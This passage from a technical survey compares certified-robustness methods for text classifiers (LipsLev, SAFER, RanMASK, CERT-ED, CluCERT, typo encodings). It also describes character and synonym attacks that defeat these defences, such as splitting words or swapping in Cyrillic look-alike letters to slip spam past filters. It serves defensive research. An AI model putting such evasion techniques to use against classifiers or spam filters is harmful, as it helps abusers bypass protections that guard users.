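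The restriction on the network also lowers accuracy. On unaltered SST-2 reviews, networks of this type scored between 86% and 89% with ordinary training, but between 63% and 67% with the restriction. Always giving the same answer scored 55.7%. LipsLev does not yet apply to networks like BERT, which have no finite G unless their design is changed. A method for these networks would also have to account for the step that splits text into fragments.

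On SST-2, LipsLev's best certified accuracy was 18.69% for one edit and 1.83% for two, compared with 80.7% for the agglomerative typo encoding. The guarantees cover different changes, and neither set of changes contains the other. LipsLev's one-edit guarantee covers an edit anywhere in the review, including changes to a word's first letter ("ilm" for "film") and to spaces ("fi lm"). The encoding's guarantee covers a typo in every word, but only if the first and last letters stay the same. Swapping two letters counts as one typo for the encoding but as two edits in Levenshtein distance, so LipsLev's one-edit guarantee doesn't cover "flim". The encoding also uses a pre-trained BERT classifier, while LipsLev uses a small character-level network trained from scratch on SST-2.

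A fair test would use the same perturbation set for both methods. This would be easy if the set allowed one edit anywhere in the text, because an evaluator could list every version (at most 33,742), encode each one and run the classifier on the distinct results. The existing typo encodings would probably lose some stability, since their clusters don't account for changes to a word's first or last letter or to spaces.

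### Voting over random synonyms

Randomized smoothing creates many random versions of the text, classifies each one and returns the most common label. It doesn't require analyzing the calculations inside the network. If an attacker's changes have little effect on the random versions, they have little effect on how often each label is chosen.

SAFER applies this to synonyms. Each random version of a text x replaces every word w with a word drawn with equal probability from a sampling set P(w). P(w) is separate from B(w), the set of synonyms the attacker may use. Let p_c(x) be the share of random versions of x that the underlying classifier labels c.

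The guarantee depends on how far the sampling sets of synonyms overlap. For a single word, the overlap is

q(w) = min over w̃ ∈ B(w) of |P(w) ∩ P(w̃)| / |P(w)|

where a word and its synonyms have sampling sets of equal size. If the attacker replaces w with w̃, one can pair up the random draws for the two words so that they agree with probability at least q(w). For the whole text, all the draws agree with probability at least q(x₁) × … × q(x_L). Only the remaining cases can change the vote, so no label's share can change by more than

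Q(x) = 1 − q(x₁) × … × q(x_L)

At worst, the correct label y loses this much and its closest rival r gains as much. The certificate is therefore

p_y(x) − p_r(x) > 2Q(x)

Suppose 20 words in a text have synonyms, and the sampling sets of each word and its synonyms share 99 of 100 members. Then Q is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, so the correct label must lead by more than 36 percentage points. That is feasible, but longer texts need more overlap. Because the lead cannot exceed 100 points, Q must be below 0.5. The IMDB reviews that Ivgi and Berant counted had an average of 97 replaceable words, and a review with that many would need a typical overlap above 99.3%.

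### When all the words in a cluster share one sampling set

SAFER reaches such high overlaps by drawing replacements from connected components of synonyms. If a component has fewer than K words (K = 100 by default), all its words share one sampling set. In a larger component, each word's sampling set is its own K nearest words.

If the chain "nice", "pleasant", "amusing", "funny" from the section on synonyms forms a complete component, SAFER with K = 100 replaces any of these words with one of the four at random. The random versions of "a nice film" and "a pleasant film" then have the same distribution, so their overlap is 1. If K were 3 and words further apart in the chain were less similar, SAFER would replace "pleasant" with "nice", "pleasant" or "amusing", and "amusing" with "pleasant", "amusing" or "funny", so the overlap between these two words would be two thirds.

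If every replaceable word in a text belongs to a small component, Q is 0 and the certificate becomes

p_y(x) > p_r(x)

The random versions depend only on which components the words belong to, so the attacker cannot influence the vote, and any lead is enough, however narrow. An encoding has the same invariance when each component has one code. SAFER replaces a word with a random member of its component and an encoding replaces it with a fixed one, but both discard which member the writer chose. For such a text, the encoding needs only one run of the classifier, and its guarantee involves no sampling.

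SAFER has an advantage over encodings when components are large, because it can give distant words different sampling sets and tolerate slightly imperfect overlap between neighbours' sets. Like IBP, it benefits because two words linked by a chain of neighbours need not be close to each other.

Choosing K involves the same trade-off as choosing between stability and fidelity. The table shows SAFER's results, in per cent, for a convolutional network on IMDB.

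| K | Unaltered reviews | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.41 |

As K grows, more components fit entirely into one sampling set, and the sets in larger components overlap more, so the gap shrinks. A larger K also lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews.

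With the same synonym sets and a convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% of IMDB reviews, only slightly more than the 79.74% certified by the IBP method of Jia and colleagues. On a set of Amazon reviews, SAFER reached 24.92% and IBP 14.00%. SAFER's larger advantage is that smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so it works with BERT, where certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.35%. An ordinary BERT scored 91% on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under the TextFooler attack.

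All these certificates are statistical. Running the classifier on every random version is infeasible, so SAFER estimates the shares from a sample and certifies a text only if the lead is unlikely to be due to chance, for example with a 1% risk of error. The proof also applies to the vote over all random versions, whereas a deployed classifier uses a vote over fewer versions, which can occasionally give a different result, especially when the lead is narrow.

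### Hiding most of the words

SAFER requires knowing which synonyms the attacker may use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, remove this requirement by hiding words instead of replacing them with synonyms. Their method, RanMASK, keeps k randomly chosen words of a text, replaces the rest with BERT's marker for a hidden word, and takes a vote over many such versions. The attacker may change a limited number of words in any way, whether by a typo, a synonym or an unrelated word.

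Suppose the text has h words and the attacker changes d of them. If all d happen to be hidden, the classifier receives the same input as before. The probability that at least one changed word is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a news article of 40 words with 90% of them hidden, k is 4. If the attacker changes five words, Δ is 1 − 52,360/91,390 ≈ 0.43. The correct label can lose at most 43 percentage points, so a share above 93% is enough to guarantee that it keeps a majority.

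RanMASK uses a less strict condition, p_y(x) − βΔ > 0.5, where β is the probability that the classifier is correct on the original text when at least one of the changed positions is visible. This is valid because the attacker can only take away votes that the correct label had. But β depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimated it for randomly chosen positions, found it close to p_y(x), and used p_y(x) in its place. An attacker would instead choose the positions that matter most, for which β may be higher than p_y(x).

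A ten-word review shows why this is a problem. Suppose the classifier receives four words at a time, always outputs "positive" when "love" is visible, and outputs "positive" 75% of the time when "love" is hidden. "Love" is visible in 40% of the versions, so the share of "positive" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. For one changed word, Δ is 0.4. RanMASK's condition gives 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.51 and certifies the review. But if the attacker replaces "love" with a token that makes the classifier output "negative" whenever it is visible, the share falls to 0.45 and the label changes. Setting β to 1 would avoid the error but make the certificates smaller.

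RanMASK's published figures therefore depend on this approximation. With 90% of the words hidden, a classifier for AG-News had 91.1% accuracy on unaltered articles, and at least half of the articles were certified against five changed words. On SST-2, with 70% of the words hidden, accuracy on unaltered text was 83.3%, and at least half of the reviews were certified against two changed words. When Zeng and colleagues hid 90%, accuracy fell to 49.6%. A news article contains many clues to its topic, but the classification of a short review may depend on one adjective, which is usually hidden.

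Each certificate used 5,000 random versions and a confidence level of 95%. For example, if 4,500 of the 5,000 get the correct label, the true share is at least about 89.3%, with 95% confidence.

### Deleting words to cover insertions

A certificate for word substitutions no longer holds if the attacker inserts a word, because every later word moves to a new position. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) covers insertions and deletions. It deletes words at random and closes the gaps, so two texts that differ by one extra word become identical when that word is deleted.

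Let p be the probability of deleting each word. After r substitutions, all the changed words disappear with probability pʳ, so no label's share can change by more than 1 − pʳ. The correct label stays ahead if

p_y(x) − p_r(x) > 2(1 − pʳ)

where p_r(x) is again the share of the closest rival. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case, so the same limit holds for any mixture of r inserted, deleted and substituted words. If p is 0.9 and the correct label leads by 95% to 5%, the certificate covers five edits.

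Even when the vote is unanimous, the lead cannot exceed 1, so pʳ must be above 0.5. That allows at most 3 edits when p is 0.8, 6 when it is 0.9 and 13 when it is 0.95, however long the text is. The next table shows results for RoBERTa, a network of the same type as BERT. Spam-assassin contains emails, LUN contains reliable and unreliable news, and SatNews contains satirical and genuine news.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with random deletion | Median edits certified |
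|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.84 | 93.33 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47 | 88.26 | 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.02 | 97.81 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16 | 98.28 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22 | 92.07 | 8 |

For spam and unreliable news, the median certificate reaches the maximum for that deletion rate, so only a higher rate could extend it. The method was at least as good as random masking on the four datasets with longer texts, and about three times as fast because RoBERTa had less text to process. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, which increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude.

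A certificate that covers more texts is not necessarily more useful. A certificate for eight edits to a SatNews article covers at least 10⁵⁴ texts, since each edit may introduce any of about 50,000 tokens, but all of these texts leave most of the article intact. The perturbation sets for typos in SST-2 contain an average of 10⁹⁷ versions of a much shorter text, but each word has at most one typo.

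Random deletion cannot match an encoding's guarantee against changes to every word. For a 20-word sentence, the probability of deleting every word, p²⁰, would have to be above 0.5, which requires deleting each word with probability p above 0.966. The classifier would then receive fewer than one word on average. A different smoothing method would not help, because an attacker who can change every word in any way can turn a positive review into a negative one. A guarantee for accurate classifiers must therefore restrict either how many words change, as random masking and deletion do, or what each word can become, as SAFER, IBP and encodings do.

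### Large language models

A black-box method can in principle certify a large language model that is available only through a paid service. *CluCERT* does this for ChatGPT-3.5. It first has the model rank the words of a text by importance and keeps only the most important ones. It then generates 1,000 versions of this shortened text by replacing random words with synonyms, represents each version as a vector and groups similar vectors into clusters. The model classifies the versions in the largest cluster, and *CluCERT* applies a certificate like RanMASK's to the vote.

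These are clusters of whole texts, unlike the word clusters of an encoding. They are meant to remove versions in which the random synonyms have changed the meaning. The table gives the average number of changed words per certificate. GSM8K consists of math word problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG-News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK on the shortened text | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
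| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering accounts for only a small part of the improvement, and it undermines the proof. The theorem limits how much an attacker can change each label's share of the vote among all random versions, but the certificate uses the shares within the largest cluster. Suppose 51% of the versions form a cluster that the model labels positive, and the other 49% form one it labels negative. Only the largest cluster votes, so the vote is unanimously positive. An attacker who moves a few per cent of the versions into the negative cluster can make the vote unanimously negative.

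CluCERT's guarantee has other gaps. The proof assumes that hiding a changed word removes its influence, but CluCERT replaces the hidden word with one of its synonyms, so the attacker's choice can still affect the result. SAFER deals with this by requiring overlap between sampling sets. CluCERT also replaces a worst-case quantity with p_y(x), as RanMASK does, and justifies this by assuming that the model's answer is independent of whether the changed words are visible. Finally, its certificates apply to the shortened text. Changing one word of the original could make the language model keep different words, so a certificate for three changes to the shortened text may not cover even one change to the original. CluCERT's figures are better evidence of how stable the model's answers are under random synonyms than of what an attacker can do.

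### The methods side by side

The table compares these methods with the typo encodings of Jones and colleagues. A deterministic guarantee does not depend on chance but may fail to cover some robust texts, while an exact one determines whether each text is robust.

| Method | Perturbation set | Guarantee | Models supported | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo encoding | One typo in every word, outer letters fixed | Exact | Any classifier trained on codes, including BERT | One run per reachable code, usually fewer than nine |
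| IBP | A listed synonym for every word | Deterministic | Networks with a rule for every step, mostly shallow ones | One pass with two limits per number |
| LipsLev | One or two character edits anywhere | Deterministic | Convolutional networks that read characters | One pass |
| *SAFER* | A listed synonym for every word | Statistical | Any classifier | Many runs on random versions |
| RanMASK | Any change to a few words | Statistical, with an approximation that can fail | Any classifier, ideally trained on masked text | 1,000 runs to predict, 5,000 to certify |
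| CERT-ED | A few words inserted, deleted or substituted | Statistical | Any classifier, ideally trained on text with deletions | 1,000 runs to predict, 4,000 to certify |
| *CluCERT* | Any change to a few words of a shortened text | Statistical, with gaps in the proof | Language models available only through queries | Up to 1,000 queries, plus those for shortening |

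## What happens when the assumed substitutions do not match the attacker's?

The typo encodings guarantee 80.7% accuracy on SST-2, but only against an attacker who follows the typo rule. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* tested two defences against an attacker who does not have to. It lists five restrictions, which it calls the Pruthi-Jones constraints:

- The attacker alters each word at most once.
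- The first character of a word stays the same.
- The last character of a word stays the same.
- Words of fewer than four characters stay as they are.
- The attacker uses only lowercase English letters.

The typo rule in Jones and colleagues does not protect short words. The restriction to lowercase letters also stops the attacker from splitting a word with a space.

The first defence was a version of Pruthi and colleagues' typo corrector, and the second was a BERT classifier trained on agglomerative clusters. Accuracy on 872 unaltered reviews from SST-2 was 88.5% with the first and 83.9% with the second. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified reviews for which the attack then found an alteration that caused a misclassification.

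| Constraints on the attacker | Typo corrector | Agglomerative clusters |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| All except the protection of short words | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| All except one alteration per word | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| All except the fixed last character | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| All except the fixed first character | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| All except lowercase letters only | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

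With all five constraints, the attack on the clusters succeeded for 7 of 732 reviews, or about 1%. This is consistent with the guarantee, since the exhaustive check by Jones and colleagues found damaging typos for about 3% of the correctly classified reviews. Allowing changes to short words made no difference because the encoding already covers those changes.

The 5.46% for repeated alterations is probably far too low. Two edits inside a long word can easily produce a string that isn't a typo of any known word. But the first edit often leaves the word's encoding unchanged, so a search that evaluates one edit at a time does not detect that a second would help.

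### Why the encoding fails so completely

A vocabulary word shares its code only with strings that have the same first and last letters, so any edit that changes either letter also changes the code. The new code may belong to an unrelated cluster or be BERT's marker for a hidden word, and either way the original word is lost. Adding a space inside a word has a similar effect, because the encoding treats the two parts as separate words. Here are some examples from successful attacks on the clusters.

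| Original | Altered | What BERT receives |
|---|---|---|
| charming | æharming | the hidden-word marker |
| affecting | aff ecting | adolf eating |
| desperate | desp rate | deep role |
| astounding | asto nding | also nothing |

Spelling correctors make similar mistakes. The corrector turned "ch rming" into "cold running" and "antounding" into "annoying", which reversed the reviewer's opinion. An attacker with no constraints needed an average of 1.28 edits per review against the corrector and 1.47 against undefended BERT.

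*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks* concludes that such defences make classifiers look more robust than they are, and considers adversarial training more promising. It argues that the assumed constraints preserve the meaning of every word, but a reader can often understand a review's opinion even if one word is unrecognizable, so an attacker has no reason to follow those constraints.

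Spammers could add spaces to words to evade filters. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, added spaces to common spam keywords and sent the messages to phones with filtering apps. The share of spam that the Android app Mezo caught fell from 89.6% to 47.3%.

None of these attacks violated the certificate, which covers only the stated perturbation set. The 80.7% is misleading only if someone takes it as the accuracy against misspellings in general. But an encoding can lose nearly all its accuracy just outside that set. When the attacker could use characters other than lowercase letters, accuracy fell to about 1.6%, even with the other four constraints in place.

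### What a larger perturbation set would cost

A developer could add the missing alterations to the set and rebuild the clusters. The cost depends on which alterations they add.

Covering symbols inside words requires little change to the encoding. Suppose the attacker may insert a symbol that occurs in no vocabulary word, such as "%", or substitute it for an interior letter. If two words can both become "b%st" by substitution, they differ only in that letter, like "best" and "bust", so they already share a typo. If one word becomes a string by substitution and another becomes the same string by insertion, deleting one letter turns the first word into the second, so they also already share a typo. The symbol therefore creates no new links between words, so the connected components stay the same and the developer only has to make the encoding recognize the additional strings.

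Changes to the outer letters are much harder to cover, because they make many more words share a typo. "Best" can become "west", which shares the typo "wost" with "worst", so "best" and "worst" belong to the same component. "Good" and "bad" are linked through "god", which is one deletion from "good" and shares the typo "bod" with "bad". The number of variants grows by only 104 for a word with no two adjacent letters alike. By the same count as before, such a word of n letters has 52n + 26 variants instead of 52n − 78, so "movie" has 286 instead of 182.

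All two-letter words would need the same code, because any two of them share a typo made from the first letter of one and the last letter of the other. For example, "to" and "is" share "ts". BERT could then no longer distinguish "no" from "is". If the attacker can change any letter, longer words that differ by one letter also share a typo, so all 11,365 words in the largest component of Siew's network would need the same code. Words two edits apart would share a typo too, which would make the component larger.

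Such mergers greatly reduce fidelity. If k equally frequent words make up a share S of all text, giving them the same code lowers Fid by S(1 − 1/k). For ten words that make up 20% of the text, the loss is 0.18. Agglomerative clustering would avoid some of these mergers, but it would still tend to join words one edit apart, such as "best" and "west", as it does under the existing typo rule.

Allowing two edits per word would also force large mergers, even with the first and last letters fixed. If two words of two to six letters share their first and last letters, each has at most four interior letters. At most four edits therefore separate the words, and two edits to each are enough to produce a common string. For example, "super" and "sour" can both become "sur". Perfect stability would therefore leave at most 26 × 26 = 676 codes for all words of two to six letters. The existing typo rule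 already has this effect on words of two to four letters.

If an attacker can split any word by inserting a space, every word of at least two letters has at least two reachable codes, whatever the clusters, because a split word is encoded as two codes instead of one. Most sentences with 14 or more such words would then exceed the limit of 10,000 codes for the exact check. The exact check remains possible if the attacker is assumed to split only one or two words per sentence, but the guarantee then does not cover an attacker who splits more.

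### Does adversarial training carry over to new alterations?

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, but it may have an advantage over encodings because a network might learn to handle alterations it has not seen in training.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks* found that training against character edits did little to protect against word substitutions, and vice versa. Training BERT on reviews with one damaging character edit lowered the success rate of such attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%, but word substitutions succeeded about 95% of the time with or without this training. Training on word substitutions lowered the success rate of word substitutions to 71.4%, but character attacks still succeeded 67.3% of the time. The 20.3% is not comparable with the 100% for the encoding, because the attacker was allowed only one edit.

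Salman and colleagues tested more directly whether training on some kinds of alteration helps with others. They trained BERT to recognize spam in text messages, adding altered copies of a tenth of the training spam to the data. They trained one version on two kinds of alteration, inserted letters and invisible characters, and another on all nine kinds in the study. The table shows the percentage of altered spam that each version caught, for the seven kinds left out of the first version's training.

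| Alteration | No adversarial training | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letters | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Similar-looking characters, such as 0 for o | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Words with similar meanings | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |
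| Hidden codes that reverse the displayed text | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over almost completely within a family of similar alterations. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because BERT already caught 94% to 97% of this spam without adversarial training, which left little room for improvement. They also appear to have tested the retrained networks on altered messages from the earlier experiments. As with the tests of SEM, alterations chosen specifically against the retrained networks might fool them more often.

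The clear failure was on spam with look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin one. Training on other alterations nearly doubled the share of this spam that BERT caught, but a fifth still got through. The typo encoding failed more abruptly, losing almost all its accuracy once the attacker could use other characters.

An encoding can handle look-alike letters more easily than adversarial training can, because a fixed table can convert each one back to the Latin letter it resembles before the lookup. This works no matter how many letters the attacker replaces, and it does almost no harm to English text, but the guarantee holds only if the table is complete.

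The reversing codes carried over fairly well, with a gap of only four points. They also matter less in practice because they did not survive delivery as text messages, while invisible characters and look-alike letters did on both an Android phone and an iPhone. Developers can run similar delivery tests to decide which alterations to include in their perturbation set, instead of relying on assumptions in earlier papers.

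### When the set includes changes of meaning

A perturbation set can also be too large. One successful attack in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks* changed "not able to be searched" to "Got able to be searched". The task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and without "not" the original label may no longer be correct. The Pruthi-Jones constraints would have prevented this change because the edit replaces the first letter of a short word and uses a capital.

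Changes of meaning are much more common in synonym sets. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news articles that the PWWS attack had altered to fool BERT. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet for any sense of a word, not just the one the article uses. In one article, it replaced "blood" with "lineage", so a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood instead "analyzed his lineage". Across all the articles, PWWS replaced 26,600 words, 5,398 (20%) with a synonym for the right sense and 20,055 (75%) with a synonym for a different sense. An appendix gives slightly lower figures for the same attack, 16% and 73%.

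Chiang and Lee also compared a word's 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours with 30 candidates that BERT produced with the original word either hidden or visible. The table gives the average number of candidates of each type.

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted embeddings | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, different sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
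| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Antonyms are rare, and the counter-fitted lists contain none. The main problem is words that WordNet doesn't relate to the original. Some of these may still be acceptable substitutes, since WordNet is incomplete and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge them. The lists also contain 30 neighbours per word, while most work on certification uses eight to ten. The nearest neighbours are probably better substitutes than the average of the 30.

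Whether a bad substitute makes a certificate harmful depends on the task. TextFooler changed "arthritis patients in Singapore" to "bursitis patients in Malaysia". For topic classification, it is reasonable to require the same label, because the article's topic stays the same. But suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and both sentences are "The patients live in Singapore". The correct answer is yes, but it becomes no if "Malaysia" replaces "Singapore" in one of them. If the perturbation set allows this substitution, a classifier can be certified on the original pair only if it also wrongly answers yes to the altered pair.

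If the test set contains both pairs and the attacker can swap the two names in either direction, a classifier that answers both correctly has a robust accuracy of zero on them, while one that always answers yes gets 50%. Training for certification would therefore reward a network for ignoring a difference that changes the correct answer. An encoding that gave both names the same code would make that difference impossible to detect.

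A stricter distance limit, such as a lower δ in SEM, would remove unrelated words but would not reliably remove words with the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee measured how well similarity in the counter-fitted space separates right-sense synonyms from other candidates, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 for antonyms and at least 0.90 for random words, but only 0.63 for synonyms of a different sense. It was 0.43 for other forms of the same word, so these tend to be even closer to the original than right-sense synonyms are.

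Chiang and Lee recommend identifying a word's sense before looking up its synonyms. Interval bound propagation could use the resulting synonym lists because it allows a different set of substitutions at each position, but a word-by-word encoding could not adapt its codes to a word's sense in context.

### When the defender does not know the synonym list

Even a list without bad substitutes protects only against attackers who choose words from it, and existing attacks use very different lists. According to Chiang and Lee, the genetic attack considers a word's eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space and TextFooler considers 50. PWWS uses WordNet, and BERT-Attack takes 48 suggestions from BERT. For the word "team" in one news article, the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours and the 30 words BERT suggests when "team" is hidden have only "group" and "computer" in common. A perturbation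 set built from the counter-fitted list would include poor substitutes such as "remit" and "appliance" but omit "crew", which BERT suggests when it can see the original word.

One reply is that attackers also have limited options, because they usually want readers to understand the text as before. They therefore need real synonyms, and a good enough list would contain most of those. This is a reasonable argument for better lists, but it does little to defend the current ones. Chiang and Lee's counts show how many listed words are synonyms, but not how many synonyms the lists omit, and an attacker could exploit those omissions.

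Defenders could also combine several synonym lists, but each added pair either leaves the connected components unchanged or merges two of them. The lists that Jia and colleagues used already put "good" and "terrible" in the same component. For interval bound propagation, extra synonyms can only widen the bounds. The combined list would also inherit the mistakes in each list, so it would include more substitutions that change the meaning.

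RanMASK and CERT-ED avoid this mismatch by allowing any replacement, but their certificates cover only a few changed words. They seem the better choice when an attacker is likely to change two or three words and could replace them with any others. A substitution list is more useful against an attacker who may change every word but has to keep the meaning, if the list is good.

A developer can describe every possible typo as a series of character insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps, and then decide which to cover. No comparable rule generates all the synonyms of a word, so a developer can't tell from a synonym list alone how much it leaves out. They could estimate this by attacking the certified classifier with synonyms from a different source, and report the resulting accuracy next to the certified accuracy.
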